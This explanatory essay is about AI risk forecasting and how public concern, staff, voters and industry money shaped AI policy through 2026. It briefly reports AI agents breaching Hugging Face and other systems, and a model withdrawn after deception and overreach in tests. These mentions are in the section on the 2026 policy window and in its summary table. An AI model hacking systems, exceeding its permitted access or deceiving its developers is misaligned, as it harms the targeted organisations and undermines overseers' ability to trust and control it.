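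Some warnings can be tied to a capability instead of a date. For example, a frontier safety framework can require a company to have certain safeguards before it releases a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. That rule is as useful in 2040 as in 2027, and it isn't discredited if the model arrives later than expected. Campaigners still like dates, because a warning without one gives other people less reason to hurry.

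Forecasters can earn trust by publishing their scores, including bad ones. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no prediction is (p − x)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that a capability arrives before 2028, and another gives 10%. If it arrives, they score 0.16 and 0.81. If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.01. One prediction can't show who is better, but an average over dozens can. Forecasters who are confident and wrong score far worse than those who admit doubt.

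Explaining errors is also important. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about false alarms, because this can reduce scepticism and strengthen trust. Lifland and Kokotajlo were similarly open when they compared METR's time horizons with their predictions. They reported that progress had been slightly faster than in a typical run of their original model, but only 66% as fast as on their published graph, which contained a mistake. Scoring by outsiders would be more convincing, because forecasters who grade themselves choose which predictions to count and how to average them.

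Forecasters should also explain their probabilities, because people may ignore low ones. In the road-salting experiment, a 20% chance of freezing justified spending $1,000 on salt because failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Someone who warns of a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2030 should likewise say what the precautions would cost, how much harm they might prevent and why 20% is high enough to act on.

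## Whether culture and concern change decisions

AI companies and governments can believe a warning and still do nothing about it. Safety culture and public concern help only if they change what the people in charge decide.

### Staff, customers and investors

Staff have the most direct influence, because a company can't build much without them. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

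Staff don't always use their power to push for caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Many employees stood to gain from a planned share sale. The board had the authority to replace Altman but couldn't enforce its decision when almost all the staff opposed it.

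Worried engineers may have less power to influence a company by quitting as AI does more of the work, because the company loses less when they leave. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software.

Customers can push a company to be more cautious or less. Brayden King, who studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott got a lot of media coverage and their reputation was already declining. But the Pentagon stopped using Claude because it considered Anthropic too cautious. Investors mostly care about safety when an accident would cost them money, so they may overlook a danger to everyone else.

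### How closely laws follow opinion

Voters can press legislators to act, but legislators follow public opinion unevenly. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large or the issue was prominent.

Martin Gilens and Page reached a bleaker conclusion in 2014 from 1,779 proposed policy changes. Once they accounted for the preferences of rich Americans and interest groups, the average citizen's preferences had almost no effect. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. Critics replied that rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues, so their influence is hard to separate. A later analysis of the cases where they disagreed found that the rich got their way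 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

Attention to an issue seems to affect whether the law matches public opinion. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion with the law on 39 policies in the American states. The law matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on issues that got more attention.

Broad but shallow concern can achieve little because few people vote on it. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 want strict AI laws but only 1,000 would change their vote over it. Another 2,000 would vote against any legislator who supports such laws, because they fear for jobs at a local AI company. A legislator who supported the laws would then lose a net 1,000 votes. Many legislators may make a similar calculation about AI, since only about 1% of Americans name any kind of technology as the country's most important problem.

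Low attention also helps lobbyists. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business usually wins in "quiet politics", when an issue is technical and few voters are watching, because legislators then rely on business for expertise. Business loses much of that advantage once the public takes an interest.

### Policy windows

Governments can ignore a problem for years and then act on it within weeks. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this in 1984 with a theory based on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. Problems, proposals and the political mood develop largely independently. Occasionally an accident or an election opens a policy window, a short period in which advocates can attach a ready-made proposal to a problem that politicians suddenly want to solve. The window closes when attention moves on, or when officials feel they have done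 enough.

American drug law changed in this way. Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly over high prices, but by early summer 1962 opponents had weakened the resulting bill. That July, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Kelsey had repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it.

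By October Congress had passed a law that made companies prove their drugs worked before selling them. A rule about effectiveness had little to do with the harm thalidomide did, but the proposal was ready. The law left out Kefauver's provisions on prices. Kelsey's caution had protected Americans before the public knew of the danger, and public alarm then led Congress to require some of that caution by law.

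A period of strong public concern can also pass without changing policy. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks fell six votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Congress passed a narrower gun law in 2022, about a month after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas.

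### The window of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That same month, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). More incidents came to light, but the Senate was in recess until 14 September (Irwin, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, 2026).

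Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had a quicker effect. By 10 September the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill in the Senate. People familiar with the talks said the resignation had largely motivated the bill, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce it within a week.

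Six days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the November elections as essentially gone. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Kefauver had spent three years on drug legislation before the thalidomide story broke, whereas these senators were apparently still working out what their bill should contain. They also had little time before an election and faced a president who opposed them.

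Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the first sweeping written proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. According to their summary, it would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison.

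Fear of catastrophe motivated the bill from Sanders and Casar to ban AI "superintelligence". Sanders compared the possible harm to Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher. But it has not passed, and was unlikely to in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same danger, praised the sponsors but wanted something more measured.

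The bill's wording could also hurt its chances if there is another opportunity to pass it. It bans any system with a "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Its sponsors had said that today's models can already do this. As Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out, the bill would therefore, by their own account, outlaw AI that companies are using now. Some supporters may want that, but a legislator who only wants to prevent future superintelligence would have good reason to vote no.

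In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Such a bill might attract some Republicans. METR had published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research the day before Casar first posted about such a ban. The timing suggests one way that openness inside a company could influence politics, though it doesn't prove a connection.

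The incidents also led to a new organisation in Congress. On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus, and its announcement cited the Hugging Face breach, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). The caucus has no power to regulate, but it can keep draft legislation up to date until the next accident. In December, House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws, according to Johnson's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026).

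### The votes against data centres

Public pressure had far more effect on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict them, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some towns there banned all new data centres, and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts of power, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

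Voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, quotes an organiser in Florida who heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door. Citizens had started more than half of the measures. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, describes how opposition to data centres also helped Democrats in some state races, usually as part of a wider complaint about the cost of living.

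Some of these voters may also fear AI itself, but the measures would make sense to someone who had never heard of superintelligence. The measures also do little about superintelligence. A ban in one town mostly moves the project to another and doesn't affect how a company tests its models. Statewide pauses, which the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for, could slow construction more.

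| Outcome in 2026 | Main cause | Role of fear of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 41 local measures go against data centres | Bills, water, noise and pollution | Little |
| House "kill switch" bill | Hugging Face breach | Probably large |
| Senate negotiations, since stalled | Coxon's resignation | Large |
| Proposed ban on superintelligence, not passed | Fear of losing control of AI | Large |
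| House AI safety caucus | Breaches by AI agents | Large |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and overreach in tests | Some, along with commercial risk |

Fear of catastrophe led to proposed legislation, talks and a caucus in Washington, but no federal law. Local worries about utility bills and water changed what companies may build in dozens of towns. Comparing the two is a little unfair, because a town can ban a building by majority vote, while a federal law needs the approval of both houses of Congress and usually the president. The clearest restraint on an AI model came from inside a company.

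### Industry money and hostile officials

AI companies and their investors have organised against stricter laws, partly through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

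The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's opponents therefore removed one advocate of regulation without gaining an opponent of it, though other legislators may have learned that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opposition.

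Some officials dismiss the people who warn about AI. Vice President JD Vance said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, though a week later he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies.

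The timing suggests that new laws did more than greater public awareness to provoke this opposition. When Leading the Future launched, Americans' concern about AI had hardly changed for two years. But New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June, and in July the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. The network then made one of the RAISE Act's authors its main target. Awareness may have contributed indirectly, since worried voters make such laws easier to pass.

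Later, public anger seems to have restrained the industry. By late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. There may be other reasons for the low share, such as the cost of the New York primary. Donors can also switch to lobbying, which voters notice less.

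The money that did go to close races achieved little. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the crypto and AI industries' money in competitive races backed losers, although crypto groups spent about twice as much as AI groups. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". This was only one election, and a bad one for Republicans, so it can't show that such spending never works.

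### Where to invest

People who want to reduce the risk disagree about which of these routes deserves their money and time. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wants to build public pressure. Elmore thinks too many people in AI safety believe they can steer AI through clever private deals, without the public or the government. People worried about AI helped found both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now racing each other. A law can bind every company at once, and Elmore thinks voters will support one if campaigners present the issue as a few companies endangering everyone else.

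Elmore's plan depends on voters caring enough to act, and so far few rank AI among their top concerns. It could also make AI safety one party's cause. Elmore accepts that risk but still thinks appealing to the public is worthwhile.

Others would rather have careful people inside the companies. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that even in a company that mostly ignores the danger, about ten employees who take it seriously could put in place precautions that need few resources. They would have access to the most capable models before the public or any regulator knew what those models could do. Frances Kelsey is an encouraging precedent, since she kept thalidomide off the US market as a single reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration.

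But Kelsey worked for the government and had legal authority to refuse approval. Employees of an AI company can be overruled, lose their team or lose their job, as OpenAI's Superalignment researchers found. Careful employees also improve their company's products and protect its reputation, which may help it move faster in the AI race.

A third group would talk mainly about harms that people can already see. In a March 2026 trial by Social Change Lab, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of their willingness to act afterwards, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Trippenbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among Americans. Advocates of this approach also point to Britain's Online Safety Act, which gained support after the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful posts on social media. The act gave a regulator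 broad powers, and the government has since moved to extend them to AI chatbots.

The weakness of campaigning on concrete harms is that people may stop once they get what they asked for. A town that has blocked a data centre has no particular reason to campaign for tests of whether AI models deceive their developers. Campaigners who fear extinction but talk only about water could also lose people's trust if their real motive came out. The case for focusing on concrete harms is therefore strongest when the remedy also covers the larger danger. An independent regulator that can inspect AI models for fraud could later inspect them for dangerous capabilities, while a zoning rule could not.

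The strategies also depend on one another. David Krueger, an AI researcher, compares rules that lack supporting norms to speed limits, which many drivers treat as optional. If engineers see an AI law that way, inspectors will have trouble enforcing it. But a company's culture needs outside support too, because a company that is careful on its own can lose out to rivals. Donors should therefore ask which strategy is further behind and how soon advanced AI is likely to arrive.

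### Arrival in one year or in ten

If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027, a new public campaign will have very little time to work. Americans won't elect another Congress until November 2028, so the people who would make the decisions already hold their posts. Society would have to rely on staff who are already willing to object, release procedures that already exist, and the state laws in force by then. The best use of a year might be to agree inside each company on which test results would stop a training run, and to rewrite existing bills so that legislators could pass one quickly after an accident.

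Careful insiders are most valuable in this case. If something went badly wrong, public concern could still matter by making legislators more willing to act, but only if someone had a workable proposal to give them.

With ten years, Americans will elect Congress five more times, and a policy window is much more likely to open. If an accident serious enough to open one happens on average every four years, the chance of at least one is 22% within a year and 92% within ten. But advocates' readiness fades without upkeep, because drafts go out of date, staff change jobs and politicians retire (Sanders is already 85). If readiness halves every two years, only about 6% of it is left when a window opens in year eight.

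In ten years, AI companies could also hire new staff, replace engineers with AI and change their policies several times. Today's careful employees could be a small minority by then, so money for training newcomers and for permanent outside organisations would probably do more than further warnings.

Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that the AI Futures Project proposes an international deal to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that this would give society more time to prepare. The deal would need far more political support than any AI safety bill has had so far, and the United States would have to keep to it through at least three presidential elections.
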